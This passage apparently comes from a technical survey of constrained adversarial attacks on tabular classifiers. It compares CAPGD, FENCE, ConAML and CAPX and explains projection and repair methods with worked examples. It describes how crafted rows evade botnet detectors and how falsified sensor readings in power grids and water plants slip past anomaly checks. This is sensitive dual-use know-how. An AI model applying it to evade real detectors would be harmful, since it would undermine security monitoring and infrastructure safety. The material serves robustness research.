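3. Compute the formula. Since $1.01^{36} = 1.43077$, the installment is $11{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.43077 / 0.43077 = 365.36$.
4. Rescale. Dividing 365.36 by 1,600 gives 0.228, which replaces 0.19.

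Applying the formula to the scaled row would fail. A term of 36 months scales to 0, so $(1+R)^T$ equals 1 and the denominator equals 0. CAPGD in TabularBench therefore takes the scaler as an argument.

Type repairs should be applied to the inputs before the formula is computed. For example, if a gradient step moves the term of a 10,000 loan from 36 to 41.3 months, the formula gives an installment of 296.75. If the attack then moves the term back to 36, the installment is 35.39 too low. Repairing the term first gives an installment of 332.14, which matches the 36-month term.

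Lenders round installments to cents, so even a genuine row does not satisfy the formula exactly. For the original loan, the formula gives 332.1431 but the table contains 332.14, so a check for exact equality would reject the row the attack started from. TabularBench lets the user set a tolerance for equalities, which also absorbs rounding errors from scaling and rescaling.

The repair replaced the attack's change to the installment and increased the distance the row moved. In scaled units, the amount changed by 0.025 and the installment by 0.021, giving an L2 distance of 0.032, which is 30% more than the change in the amount alone.

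### Chains and cycles

A derived feature can be an input to another formula. Suppose the table also records the installment as a share of monthly income, and the borrower earns 4,000 a month. When the amount rises to 11,000, the share should rise from 8.30% to 9.13%. If the repair computes the share before updating the installment, the share stays at 8.30% and the row remains invalid.

When one derived feature is an input to another, the repair has to compute them in the right order. The implementer can list the inputs of each derived feature, and the repair then computes, at each step, a feature whose inputs are already final. Running all the formulas several times in a fixed order also works, but a chain of $k$ formulas in the worst order needs $k$ passes. Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD as setting each derived feature from "all other feature values" and do not mention an order,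 so a user with chained formulas has to handle the ordering.

Sorting fails if two features depend on each other. Suppose a lender charges a fee of 1% of the financed amount, and the financed amount is the requested amount plus the fee. For a request of 10,000, solving the two equations gives a financed amount of $10{,}000/0.99 = 10{,}101.01$ and a fee of 101.01. Repeated recomputation converges to the same values. Starting with no fee, the financed amount goes from 10,000 to 10,100 and then to 10,101, and each pass shrinks the remaining error by a factor of 100. For two linear formulas, repetition converges only if the product of their slopes is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Otherwise, the implementer has to solve the equations directly. In the loan example, the product is 0.01.

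Some cycles are one rule written in two ways, such as "share equals part divided by total" and "part equals share times total". If the attack raises the part from 20 to 30 out of 100, computing the share first gives 0.3 and preserves the change. Computing the part first resets it to 20, because the share is still 0.2. The user should delete one of the two rules.

Recomputation can also fail when two formulas define the same feature. For example, total debt may have to equal both mortgage plus card debt and income times a debt ratio. If the two formulas give different values, the repair overwrites the first value with the second, and only the second formula holds. Fixing this requires changing the inputs, because no single total can satisfy both formulas.

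### Zero denominators, bounds and frozen results

Many derived features are ratios, and an attack may lower the denominator to zero. TabularBench provides a division operator that returns a fallback value in this case. The fallback should match the value that the builders of the table stored for undefined ratios. If they stored −1 and the repair writes 0, the repaired row contains a value that no real row with a zero denominator has.

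At an interest rate of zero, the installment formula becomes 0/0, but the correct installment is $L/T$, or 277.78 for a loan of 10,000 over 36 months. A constant fallback therefore does not work, and the repair needs a separate branch, which TabularBench users can implement by defining their own operator. Very small rates need the same branch because, in 32-bit arithmetic, $1+R$ rounds to exactly 1 once $R$ falls below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which makes the denominator zero.

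Small denominators can also push a derived value past its bounds. A ratio grows a hundredfold when its denominator falls from 1 to 0.01. The attack should limit the inputs, because clipping the derived value to its bound would break the formula. For example, if the largest permitted installment is 1,200, the loan amount at 1% a month over 36 months can be at most about 36,129, even if the table contains larger loans. This limit depends on the rate and the term, so the attack has to recalculate it for each row. If the formula cannot be inverted, the attack can instead halve the step in the inputs until the derived value is within its bounds, provided the row before the step was valid and the formula is continuous.

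The last difficult case is a derived feature that the attacker cannot change. Recomputing it from perturbed inputs can change its value, and restoring the original value would then break the formula. The attack therefore has to restrict the inputs to combinations that still produce the original value. If the installment must stay at 332.14 and the amount rises to 11,000 over 36 months, the monthly rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.46%. With two or more free inputs, the attack can move some of them and solve for the remaining one. If the lender also fixes the rate and the term, the amount cannot change either, so the attack should freeze it and mask its gradient.

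### Families of features in FENCE

CAPGD breaks the formulas with each gradient step and mends them afterwards. FENCE treats the features that depend on each other as one family and changes the family consistently. Chernikova and Oprea designed it for security data, where engineers compute the columns from raw records such as network connections. An iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective for the features that the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest gradient.
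2. If this feature does not depend on any other, move it alone.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the family's representative feature along its gradient, and compute the other members from it with an update rule for that kind of family.
4. If the row now exceeds the budget, shrink the step.

FENCE covers totals, minima, maxima, averages, linear combinations, products and ratios. How engineers compute each one determines what a consistent update looks like.

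Ratio features often add up to 1, such as the shares of connections that end in each result code. Chernikova and Oprea give (0.20, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) as a feasible example. If an attack raises the first share to 0.50, the others have to fall by 0.30 in total. One update multiplies each of them by $0.5/0.8$, which gives (0.50, 0.081, 0.206, 0.213). This update corresponds to a simple change in the raw data. If the original shares describe 100 connections, adding 60 with the first result code produces the same shares.

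The L2 projection would instead subtract 0.10 from each of the other shares and return (0.50, 0.03, 0.23, 0.24). These shares also add up to 1, but an attacker who can add but not remove connections would need to add more than 330 to produce them. The nearest row in feature space can thus be much harder to produce in practice.

Statistical families combine a count, a total, an average, a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a port carried 15 connections of between 100 and 400 bytes each, 3,000 bytes in total. If the attacker adds five connections of 600 bytes, the total rises to 6,000, the maximum to 600 and the average from 200 to 300, while the minimum stays at 100. Simulating the change to the raw data in this way enforces more than the obvious rule that the average lies between the minimum and the maximum. For $n \ge 2$ records with minimum $a$ and maximum $b$, the average must satisfy

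$$\frac{(n-1)\,a + b}{n} \;\le\; \text{average} \;\le\; \frac{a + (n-1)\,b}{n},$$

because one record has to equal $a$ and another has to equal $b$. With three connections, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 400, the average must lie between 200 and 300. An average of 350 would require the third connection to have 550 bytes, more than the maximum.

For linear relations, the rule is simple if the representative feature is an input. When one part of a sum rises by $\delta$, the sum also rises by $\delta$. If the representative feature is the sum itself, the rule must also divide the change among the parts. For non-linear relations, the rule must use the actual formula. For example, under the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, a connection raised from 12,000 bytes in 10 packets to 20,000 bytes needs at least 14 packets.

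The feature with the largest gradient can give the wrong direction for moving the whole family. Suppose the gradient is 5 for the average and −1 for the total, and the average equals the total divided by 15. Raising the total by one unit raises the average by only 1/15, so the loss changes by $-1 + 5/15 \approx -0.67$. The loss falls even though the average has a large positive gradient. Summing these effects over the whole family gives the correct direction.

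### Shrinking a family's step to fit the budget

If the updated family takes the row outside the budget, FENCE uses binary search to find a smaller step for the representative feature. For each step it tries, it recomputes the family and measures the distance from the original row, then tries a smaller or larger step depending on the result.

Applied to the loan, with the amount as the representative feature, a budget of 0.5 and the same scaling as before, the search would look like this:

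| Scaled step in the amount | Resulting installment | L2 distance | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 863.57 | 0.520 | no |
| 0.2 | 597.86 | 0.260 | yes |
| 0.3 | 730.71 | 0.390 | yes |
| 0.35 | 797.14 | 0.455 | yes |
| 0.375 | 830.36 | 0.487 | yes |
| 0.3875 | 846.96 | 0.504 | no |

The search converges to a step of about 0.385, which corresponds to an amount of roughly 25,390. Each row tested satisfies the installment formula because the update rule recomputes the installment every time. An ordinary L2 projection of the whole row could produce a row that violates the formula.

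The search relies on distance from the original row increasing with step length. This fails if the gradient now points back towards the original value, because the row then moves closer before it moves away. Some step still fits the budget, because the row was within it before the update, but halving may not find the largest such step.

### What FENCE achieved

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on two feed-forward neural networks. One detects botnet traffic in CTU-13, and the other detects malicious internet domains from connection and byte statistics like those in the impossible domain row above. In one botnet case, adding 12 network connections changed the prediction from malicious to benign while the original malicious behaviour continued.

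FENCE worked better with the PGD objective than with the Carlini-Wagner objective. It also outperformed several baselines, and the rows it produced against one network often fooled networks with a different architecture, though with slightly lower success.

Networks trained on more imbalanced data were easier to fool. This matters in security, where attacks are rare. In CTU-13, for example, less than 1% of the rows are botnet traffic. Adversarial training, which adds attacked rows to the training data, made the networks more robust.

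FENCE guarantees feasibility only for the relations written into its update rules, and each new kind of feature family needs new code. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues found the released implementation too closely tied to botnet data for use in other domains.

### Overwriting compared with moving families

| | CAPGD | FENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Features moved per iteration | all mutable features | one feature or one family |
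| Relations handled by recomputation | equalities of the form $f = \psi$ | all relations that have an update rule |
| Remaining relations | penalties in the loss | no separate mechanism |
| Row after each iteration | may still be invalid | valid by design |
| What the user supplies | a list of constraints | update code for each kind of family |

CAPGD is much easier to set up for a new dataset because the user only has to list the constraints. It also needs few iterations because it updates all features at once. FENCE updates one feature family at a time, so an attack that depends on small changes in dozens of families takes many more steps.

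CTU-13 is the best available test of the difference, although nobody has compared the two attacks on equal terms there. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD against five networks on this dataset, and no attack succeeded. With the same budget, MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that evolves a population of candidate rows, reduced the robust accuracy of one of those networks, TabNet, from 96.1% to 0. CAPGD therefore missed valid rows that fool TabNet.

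In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attributed CPGD's failure on CTU-13 to the dataset's 360 constraints, each of which adds a penalty whose gradient may oppose the others. CAPGD has the same penalties, and its repair operator ignores the packet-size limits because they are inequalities. FENCE avoids both problems by building the constraints into each update. However, it succeeded with a different network and distance limit, so the comparison only suggests that updates that satisfy the constraints suit this kind of data better.

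### The operator in later work

Researchers still use CAPGD's operator on newer models. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used it to attack TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both are transformers pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They classify a row from a new table by reading it together with labelled example rows, called the context, without further training.

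The attack in Djilani and colleagues takes a gradient step, applies the budget projection and then applies the repair $R_\Omega$, as CAPGD did in 2024. The repair depends only on the row and its constraints, so it didn't need to be adapted to the model. They ran the attack on LCLD, URL and WiDS. The models accept at most 500 features, which ruled out wider datasets such as CTU-13 (756 features) and a malware dataset (24,222 features).

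They also ran CAA, which applies CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Under CAA, robust accuracy on LCLD fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, while STG, the most robust of the specialised networks, kept 52.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the repair, because MOEVA handles relations through a search objective and may have produced many of the successful attacks.

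Djilani and colleagues then tried to defend the models by gradually replacing context rows with attacked ones, without changing the models' parameters. On LCLD this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An STG network with conventional adversarial training reached 81.5%.

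## Projecting onto linear constraints

Projection can enforce equalities as well as the inequalities between features that recomputation leaves unrepaired. It is most practical when the rules are linear, meaning each compares a weighted sum of features with a constant. The valid rows then form a convex set, so the one nearest to the perturbed row is unique under the L2 norm. Finding it may take one line of code or require solving a full optimisation problem, depending mainly on how many constraints share features.

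### A single inequality

A linear inequality has the form $a^\top x \le b$, where the vector $a$ holds one weight per feature. The rows that satisfy it form a half-space. The shortest way back into the half-space runs along $a$, and a move of $-t\,a$ lowers the left side by $t\lVert a\rVert^2$. The projection is therefore

$$P(x) = x - \frac{\max(0,\; a^\top x - b)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\, a .$$

It costs one pass over the features in the constraint to compute the violation and another to correct it.

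Suppose a table records the lowest and highest result of a patient's blood test, and an attack produces a lowest result of 5 and a highest of 3. The constraint "lowest minus highest is at most 0" has weights $(1, -1)$, so the violation is 2 and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is 2. Projection moves each feature by 1, which gives (4, 4) at a distance of 1.41. Overwriting the lowest result with the highest gives (3, 3), at a distance of 2.

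If the attacker cannot change the highest result, the projection must not change it either. The implementer sets the weights of immutable features to zero in $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and in the correction, but keeps their original values when computing the violation. The lowest result then moves by the full 2, and (3, 3) becomes the nearest valid row.

Scaling the features changes the projection too. If feature $i$ has the raw value $s_i x_i + m_i$, then the constraint on the scaled features has weights $a_i s_i$ and limit $b - \sum_i a_i m_i$. Suppose a scaler divides hostname lengths by 200 and address lengths by 2,000, and an attack produces a hostname of 50 characters in an address of 40. Projecting the raw lengths gives 45 for both. Projecting the scaled lengths gives about 49.9 for both, because adding a character to the address changes its scaled length by a tenth as much as removing one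 from the hostname does. The attack measures its budget on scaled features, so the second projection is the appropriate one.

### A chain of orderings

Some features have to appear in increasing order, such as the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum of a set of packet sizes. Applying the half-space formula to each adjacent pair in turn can leave the values out of order after a single pass. For the values (1, 6, 2, 3, 9), the first correction changes 6 and 2 to 4 and 4. The next changes 4 and 3 to 3.5 and 3.5, so the second value, 4, is now larger than the third.

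Statisticians call the exact projection isotonic regression. The standard method, pool adjacent violators, reads the values from left to right and keeps them in blocks:

1. Start a new block with the next value.
2. If the block's average is below the average of the block before it, merge the two blocks.
3. Repeat the check until the averages are in order, then read the next value.
4. At the end, replace every value with the average of its block.

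In the example, 6 and 2 merge into a block with an average of 4. The next value, 3, is below 4, so it joins the block and lowers the average to 3.67. The result is (1, 3.67, 3.67, 3.67, 9), which is 2.94 from the starting point. Raising each value to the largest one before it would give (1, 6, 6, 6, 9), at a distance of 5. Every merge removes a block, so $n$ values need at most $n-1$ merges, and the running time grows in proportion to $n$. If all the features share the same lower and upper bounds, clipping the result to those bounds still gives the exact projection.

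### Linear equalities

For $k$ linear equalities, written as $Ax = b$ with one row of $A$ per equality, the projection is

$$P(x) = x - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}(Ax - b).$$

The vector $Ax - b$ contains the error in each equality. The correction must be a combination of the rows of $A$, because any other movement would add distance without reducing an error. The matrix $AA^\top$ accounts for the overlap between equalities that share features.

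With one equality, the formula spreads the error over the features in proportion to their weights. If total debt should equal mortgage plus card debt, but the three values are 250, 180 and 40, the error is 30 and each feature moves by 10, to 240, 190 and 50. This moves the row a Euclidean distance of 17.3, while recomputing the total from the other two features would move it 30.

Now add a second equality: liabilities equal total debt plus unpaid taxes. Liabilities are 260 and taxes are 10, so the second equality holds before the repair. Correcting the first one alone would lower the total debt to 240 and break the second. The full formula solves for both at once:

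| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 250 | 242.50 |
| Mortgage | 180 | 191.25 |
| Card debt | 40 | 51.25 |
| Liabilities | 260 | 256.25 |
| Taxes | 10 | 13.75 |

Inverting $AA^\top$ is the slowest step, and its running time grows with the cube of $k$. If the constraints and the set of immutable features are the same for every row, the attack can compute the inverse once and reuse it at every step. Each projection then takes only a few matrix multiplications. If one equality follows from the others, $AA^\top$ has no inverse. Removing the redundant equality or using a pseudo-inverse solves this.

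*ENFORCE* (2025), a method that makes neural networks obey non-linear constraints, can't reuse one matrix inverse across rows. It approximates the constraints by linear ones around each point, so it has to invert a separate matrix for every row. It runs the inversions in parallel on batches of rows, and according to the paper, this is manageable below about 1,000 constraints. CTU-13, the benchmark with the most relations, has 326 linear ones.

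An attack can also project its step, because the original row already satisfies $Ax = b$. Subtracting $A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}Ag$ from the gradient $g$ leaves a direction that preserves every equality, but taking the sign of that direction can break them. In the debt example, a gradient of (3, 1, 1) for total, mortgage and card debt becomes (2.67, 1.33, 1.33), which keeps the total equal to the sum of its parts. Taking signs gives (1, 1, 1), which would raise the total by one unit but the sum of its parts by two.

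### Shares that add up to one

Chernikova and Oprea give an example of an infeasible row whose four shares, (0.5, 0.13, 0.33, 0.4), add up to 1.36. The equality formula subtracts 0.09, a quarter of the excess, from each share and returns (0.41, 0.04, 0.24, 0.31). These shares are all positive, so this is also the nearest set of valid shares.

If the second share were 0.03 and the third 0.43, the same subtraction would leave the second at −0.06. Clipping it to zero would bring the sum to 1.06, so the other shares have to give up more. The exact method finds the right amount $\tau$ by sorting:

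1. Sort the shares from largest to smallest: 0.5, 0.43, 0.4, 0.03.
2. For each $r$, compute $\tau_r$ = (sum of the $r$ largest shares − 1) / $r$.
3. Take the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th share is still greater than $\tau_r$.
4. Subtract that $\tau_r$ from every share and set negative results to zero.

The Euclidean projection of the shares (0.50, 0.03, 0.43, 0.40) onto the constraint that they be nonnegative and sum to 1 subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from each share and sets any negative result to zero. The threshold is the sum of the $r$ largest shares minus 1, divided by $r$, where $r$ is the largest number for which the $r$-th largest share exceeds $\tau$. For $r = 4$, $\tau$ is 0.09, which is more than the smallest share, 0.03. For $r = 3$, $\tau$ is 0.11, which is less than the third-largest share, 0.40, so the projection uses $r = 3$. The result is (0.39, 0, 0.32, 0.29), which sums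 to 1. For $n$ shares, sorting takes most of the running time, which grows as $n \log n$.

The same idea handles any single equality $a^\top u = b$ together with bounds $l_i \le u_i \le h_i$ on every feature. The solution is $u_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i - \tau a_i,\, l_i,\, h_i)$ for some $\tau$. The sum $a^\top u$ never increases as $\tau$ grows, so bisection finds the right $\tau$, as it does for bounds combined with an L2 budget.

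### Several inequalities that share features

In general, the projection solves

$$\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - z\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Au = b, \quad Gu \le h,$$

where $z$ is the row after the attack's step and $G$ and $h$ hold the inequalities. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the attack knew which inequalities hold with equality at the solution, it could add them to $A$, drop the rest and use the formula for equalities. But any subset of them might. WiDS has 30 linear relations, and if all were inequalities, there would be more than a billion subsets. Solvers avoid trying them all, but they need many iterations, and the attack has to solve a new program for every row at every step.

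#### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

A simple approach is to project onto each constraint in turn and repeat until all of them hold. If the linear constraints are consistent, this always converges to a valid row, though not necessarily the nearest one.

Projecting $z = (1, 0.5)$ onto the constraint $x_2 \le 0$ gives $(1, 0)$, and projecting that onto $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$. Both constraints now hold, so the process stops at a distance of 1.12 from $z$. The nearest valid point is $(0.25, -0.25)$, at a distance of 1.06. The first projection was unnecessary, because projecting $z$ directly onto the second constraint also brings $x_2$ below zero and reaches the nearest point in one step.

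Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by storing the last move it made for each constraint and undoing that move before it projects onto the constraint again.

| Step | Alternating projections | Dykstra's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Round 1, $x_2 \le 0$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Round 1, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Round 2, $x_2 \le 0$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
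| Round 2, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) |

In round 2, the algorithm first adds back the 0.5 it subtracted from $x_2$. The result, (0.5, 0), already satisfies the first constraint. The algorithm then adds back the (0.5, 0.5) it subtracted for the second constraint, which gives the starting point (1, 0.5), and projects that point onto the second constraint. Further rounds don't change the result.

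Dykstra's algorithm needs little extra memory. Each move is a multiple of the constraint's weights, so the algorithm stores only one number per inequality. It usually approaches the nearest point without reaching it, so stopping early may leave small violations. If all the constraints are equalities, plain alternation also converges to the nearest point, and the extra bookkeeping is unnecessary.

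#### Splitting equalities from bounds

In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) built a projection layer that makes a neural network's output satisfy convex constraints. They split the projection into two easy pieces, however many inequalities there are. For inequalities $l \le Cy \le h$, they add an auxiliary variable for each entry of $Cy$. The definitions of these variables are equalities, and the inequalities become bounds on the variables. One piece is then projection onto linear equalities, and the other is clipping to the bounds.

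The layer combines the two with the Douglas-Rachford algorithm, which keeps a running point $s$ and repeats three operations:

1. Project $s$ onto the equalities, which gives $z$.
2. Reflect $s$ through $z$ to get $2z - s$, pull its feature part towards the row that the layer is projecting, and clip. This gives $t$.
3. Move $s$ by a multiple of $t - z$.

The layer returns $z$ after a fixed number of iterations. Because $z$ is the output of the projection onto the equalities, it satisfies every equality exactly but may slightly violate the inequalities. Clipping at the end would fix the bounds but break the equalities. An attack that uses such a layer can instead tighten the inequalities by a small margin, so that a row that slightly violates the tightened inequalities is still valid.

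#### What a quadratic program costs

General solvers have become much faster at solving many problems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) handles batches of up to 16,384 quadratic programs and stops working on each one once it converges. It uses an interior-point method, which keeps a safety margin on every inequality, shrinks the margins step by step and solves a linear system in each iteration. In the paper's benchmarks, it was up to 18.8 times as fast as Moreau, another solver with a GPU version, and up to 4.26 times as fast as PIQP running on eight processor cores.

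The programs in a batch must have the same size and the same pattern of nonzero weights, though the numbers may differ. Projection steps meet this requirement because only $z$ changes from row to row. However, Song and colleagues designed the solver for robotics, and their benchmarks do not include attacks on tabular models.

Batching quadratic programs does not always make them faster to solve. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) reports 15.8 milliseconds to solve and differentiate one program with 1,000 variables, and 260 milliseconds for 16 of them in a loop. Its batched version was 1–12% slower than the loop.

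At 15.8 milliseconds per program, a ten-step attack on the 389 botnet rows that Simonetto and colleagues attacked in 2021 would spend about a minute on projections. Running the same attack once on all 198,128 rows of CTU-13 for adversarial training would take almost nine hours of projections. The actual times would probably be shorter, because CTU-13 has 756 features and an attack needs no derivative of the solution. Still, these figures suggest that exact projection is fast enough for evaluating a model but slow for training one.

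Solvers stop when the remaining error falls below a tolerance, so the validity check needs a tolerance at least as large.

### Attacks that respect linear constraints

According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks in their review adapt an attack designed for images, usually by adding projection steps or penalties.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented one of the earliest attacks built around linear constraints in *ConAML*, which studies attackers who tamper with sensors in power grids and water plants. Physical laws relate the sensor readings. For instance, the current through a cable must equal the sum of the currents through its branches. An error check removes readings that break such rules.

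#### How ConAML builds a step

ConAML relies on the fact that if the original readings satisfy the equalities $\Phi M = c$, the changed readings satisfy them exactly when the change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Phi\Delta = 0$. Sums and multiples of valid changes are therefore also valid, so the attack can add up many small steps without repairing the result afterwards.

To obtain a valid step, the method divides the sensors that the attacker controls into independent and dependent ones. It keeps the gradient entries of the independent sensors and computes the dependent entries from them using the equality constraints. It then scales the step so that the largest change equals a fixed size.

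This satisfies the constraints, but it is not the projection of the gradient, and the difference can reverse the attack's direction. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a loss of $2x^2 + 2y^2$, the constraint $2x + y = 2$ and the current point (0.4, 1.2). The gradient there is (1.6, 4.8). Three ways of turning it into a valid step give:

| Method | Step before scaling | First-order change in the loss |
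|---|---|---|
| Keep the entry for $x$, compute $y$ | (1.6, −3.2) | −12.8 |
| Keep the entry for $y$, compute $x$ | (−2.4, 4.8) | +19.2 |
| Project the gradient | (−1.6, 3.2) | +12.8 |

If $x$ is the independent variable, the step lowers the loss that the attack is trying to raise, because the method discards the gradient entry for $y$, which is the larger one. The projected gradient never points toward lower loss, because its first-order effect on the loss equals its own squared length. An attack can also keep ConAML's division of the sensors and correct the direction with the chain rule. With $y = 2 - 2x$, the loss changes by $1.6 - 2 \times 4.8 = -8$ per unit of $x$, so $x$ should fall.

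Li and colleagues avoid ordinary PGD because neural networks are not convex functions. That reason is weak because the projection requires a convex set of valid rows, which linear constraints always define. The shape of the loss affects only whether the attack finds the best row.

For inequalities, ConAML first takes an unrestricted gradient step. If the new point violates any, it returns to the last valid point and treats the violated inequalities as equalities for the next step, so the row moves parallel to their boundaries. If that step violates others, ConAML treats those as equalities too and tries again. Once it reaches a valid point, it drops these added equalities. The row keeps whatever gap it had from a boundary before the failed step, whereas a projection would place it on the boundary.

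#### Results in a power grid and a water plant

The first experiment used a simulated power grid with 46 measurements and a network that recognised falsified readings with 98.3% accuracy. The second used the seven flow meters of a water treatment testbed called SWaT, with a detector that reached 97.2% accuracy. The meters' readings must follow three rules, which amount to five linear inequalities. Li and colleagues tested white-box attackers, who know the model and all readings, and black-box attackers, who know neither the model nor the readings of the other sensors. A black-box attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and searches for a change that works for many possible values of the unknown readings.

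| System | Sensors changed | Detected, white-box | Detected, black-box | Time, no constraints | Time, white-box | Time, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 10 | 0% | 14.4% | 5.8 ms | 42 ms | 131.9 ms |
| Power grid | 13 | 0% | 4.3% | 12.9 ms | 96.8 ms | 209.6 ms |
| Power grid | 15 | 0% | 28.1% | 6.8 ms | 52.9 ms | 163.3 ms |
| Water plant | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 3.6 ms | 21.7 ms | 17.5 ms |
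| Water plant | 5 | 0% | 2.3% | 6.6 ms | 24.8 ms | 111.7 ms |
| Water plant | 7 | 2% | 1.1% | 9.2 ms | 71.5 ms | 451.8 ms |

The white-box attack took about four to eight times as long as an unconstrained one. Even the slowest attack finished well within the two to four seconds between readings in a traditional grid control system. Detection under white-box attack was at or near zero, so the wrong-direction problem cannot have been common in these experiments.

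The constraints limited what the attacker could achieve. In the water plant, the white-box attacks changed the readings by an L2 distance of 0.74 to 1.05, compared with 2.85 to 4.31 for the unconstrained attack. Controlling more sensors did not reliably help the attacker, because each additional sensor also added constraints.

Li and colleagues compared their method with an earlier attack that used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal readings, to make its outputs look physically plausible. On the power grid, the earlier attack evaded the detector every time, but more than 90% of its outputs violated the physical equalities.

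#### A less favourable retest

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, tested ConAML on the harder task of finding one change that works for every row. With linear equalities, a change that satisfies $\Phi\Delta = 0$ keeps every valid row valid, because the condition does not depend on the row. With inequalities, a change that keeps one row valid may make another invalid.

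Their own method, CAPX, minimises the size of the change plus penalties for constraint violations and for rows that do not fool the model, instead of projecting onto the constraints. Each constraint also has a multiplier that grows for as long as the constraint is violated. They compared both methods with UAP, which ignores constraints and is the image attack that ConAML extends. Changes had an L2 norm of at most 0.4, and an attack succeeded only if the changed row was both valid and misclassified.

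| Dataset | ConAML success | CAPX success | UAP time | ConAML time | CAPX time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 0% | 2.9% | 883 s | 843 s | 18.5 s |
| IDS (network traffic) | 10.3% | 58.3% | 388 s | 415 s | 7.3 s |
| IoMT (traffic of medical devices) | 35.1% | 75.4% | 337 s | 416 s | 3.6 s |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 10.7% | 49.6% | 284 s | 458 s | 2.6 s |
| WADI (water distribution) | 1.1% | 12.2% | 395 s | 415 s | 3.3 s |

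Nishad and colleagues point out that ConAML's projection step adds computation to each iteration. But UAP, which doesn't project, took between 62% and 95% as long as ConAML on four of the five datasets, and longer on LCLD. Most of the difference in running time between ConAML and CAPX must come from the loop that ConAML and UAP both run over the training rows one at a time, which CAPX replaces with a single parallel computation. The timings are therefore weak evidence against projection. ConAML accepts only linear rules, and most of LCLD's relations are non-linear, so its failure on that dataset is unsurprising.

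Nishad and colleagues had no list of rules for the two water systems, so they learned a rule from data. They looked for weights $c$ that make $x^\top c$ almost zero for every normal row, and then required attacked rows to keep $x^\top c$ below its average on normal data plus one standard deviation. In SWaT, $x^\top c$ averaged 0.0098 for normal test rows and 0.169 for anomalous ones, so the rule separates them well. In LCLD, both averages were 0.0033, so a learned rule would have been useless and the experiments used only known rules.

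The learned rule is a single half-space, so projecting onto it takes very little computation. The rule is also loose, because the vector $c$ can be the sum of several independent relations, and a row that violates one of them by +5 and another by −5 would pass. Projecting onto all the learned relations as separate equalities would correct both violations.

#### Solving for the whole change at once

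An attack can avoid repeated projection if a simple function approximates the model closely enough. *DeeBBAA* (2023) uses this approach against software that estimates a power grid's state from its measurements. The attacker trains a substitute network on past data and reformulates the attack on it as a convex program with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints. The attacker then solves this program once for each new set of measurements, without taking gradient steps.

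### Correcting one feature at a time

Like attacks, generators of synthetic tables produce rows that break rules. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a layer that enforces linear inequalities on a generator's output. The layer goes through the features in a fixed order and clips each one to the limits implied by the inequalities and the features already processed.

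Clipping features in order is safe only if the values chosen for early features leave valid values for later ones. Stoian and colleagues use the example $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2 > 5$. If the layer receives (3, 3) and keeps $x_1$ at 3, then $x_2$ must be at most 3 and greater than 5, which is impossible. To prevent this, the layer derives additional constraints before clipping. Starting from the last feature, it combines every lower bound on that feature with every upper bound, which produces new constraints that no longer contain it. In the example, this gives $x_1 > 5$. With a margin of 0.1 for strict inequalities, the layer then turns (3, 3) into (5.1, 5.1) and (7, 3) into (7, 5.1).

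Stoian and colleagues call the result optimal, apart from these margins, in the sense that no other valid row is at least as close in every feature. This is weaker than being the nearest row. For the blood test values (5, 3), the layer returns (5, 5) if it settles the lowest result first and (3, 3) if it settles the highest first. The projection, (4, 4), is also optimal in this sense and is closer than either.

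The order gives the user some control that projection lacks. An attack could put the immutable features first, followed by the features that matter most for fooling the model. The immutable features' original values come from a valid row, so they satisfy all the prepared rules and the layer would leave them unchanged. The features that follow would then keep as much of the attack's change as the rules allow. Stoian and colleagues designed the layer for generators, but they also show that it works as a separate step after a finished model, which is how an attack would use it.

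They tested the layer with five generators on six datasets, including LCLD, URL and WiDS, with up to 31 constraints each. Without the layer, between 78% and 99.9% of the rows generated for WiDS broke a constraint, but with it no row did on any dataset. Generating 1,000 rows with the layer took at most 0.03 seconds longer in 29 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, and 0.27 seconds longer in the other. The layer therefore usually added no more than 30 microseconds per row. This is hundreds of times less than the time taken by the quadratic program with 1,000 variables, though the problems in these tests were smaller.

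The preparation can take much more computation. If ten rules limit a feature from below and ten from above, eliminating it replaces 20 rules with 100. If the new rules split evenly between lower and upper limits on the next feature each time, the next two eliminations produce 2,500 rules and then more than 1.5 million. Stoian and colleagues did not see such growth in their datasets, and it happens only when many rules share features. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extends the approach to linear rules joined by "or", for which the valid rows do not form a convex set.

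## Keeping a repaired row within the perturbation budget

Repair moves a row to restore its constraints, and the budget projection moves it to limit its distance from the original. Each can undo the other, so only the condition enforced by the last operator is certain to hold. A repaired row satisfies the constraints that the repair covers but may exceed the budget, and projecting it back within the budget may make it invalid again.

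### The order in published attacks

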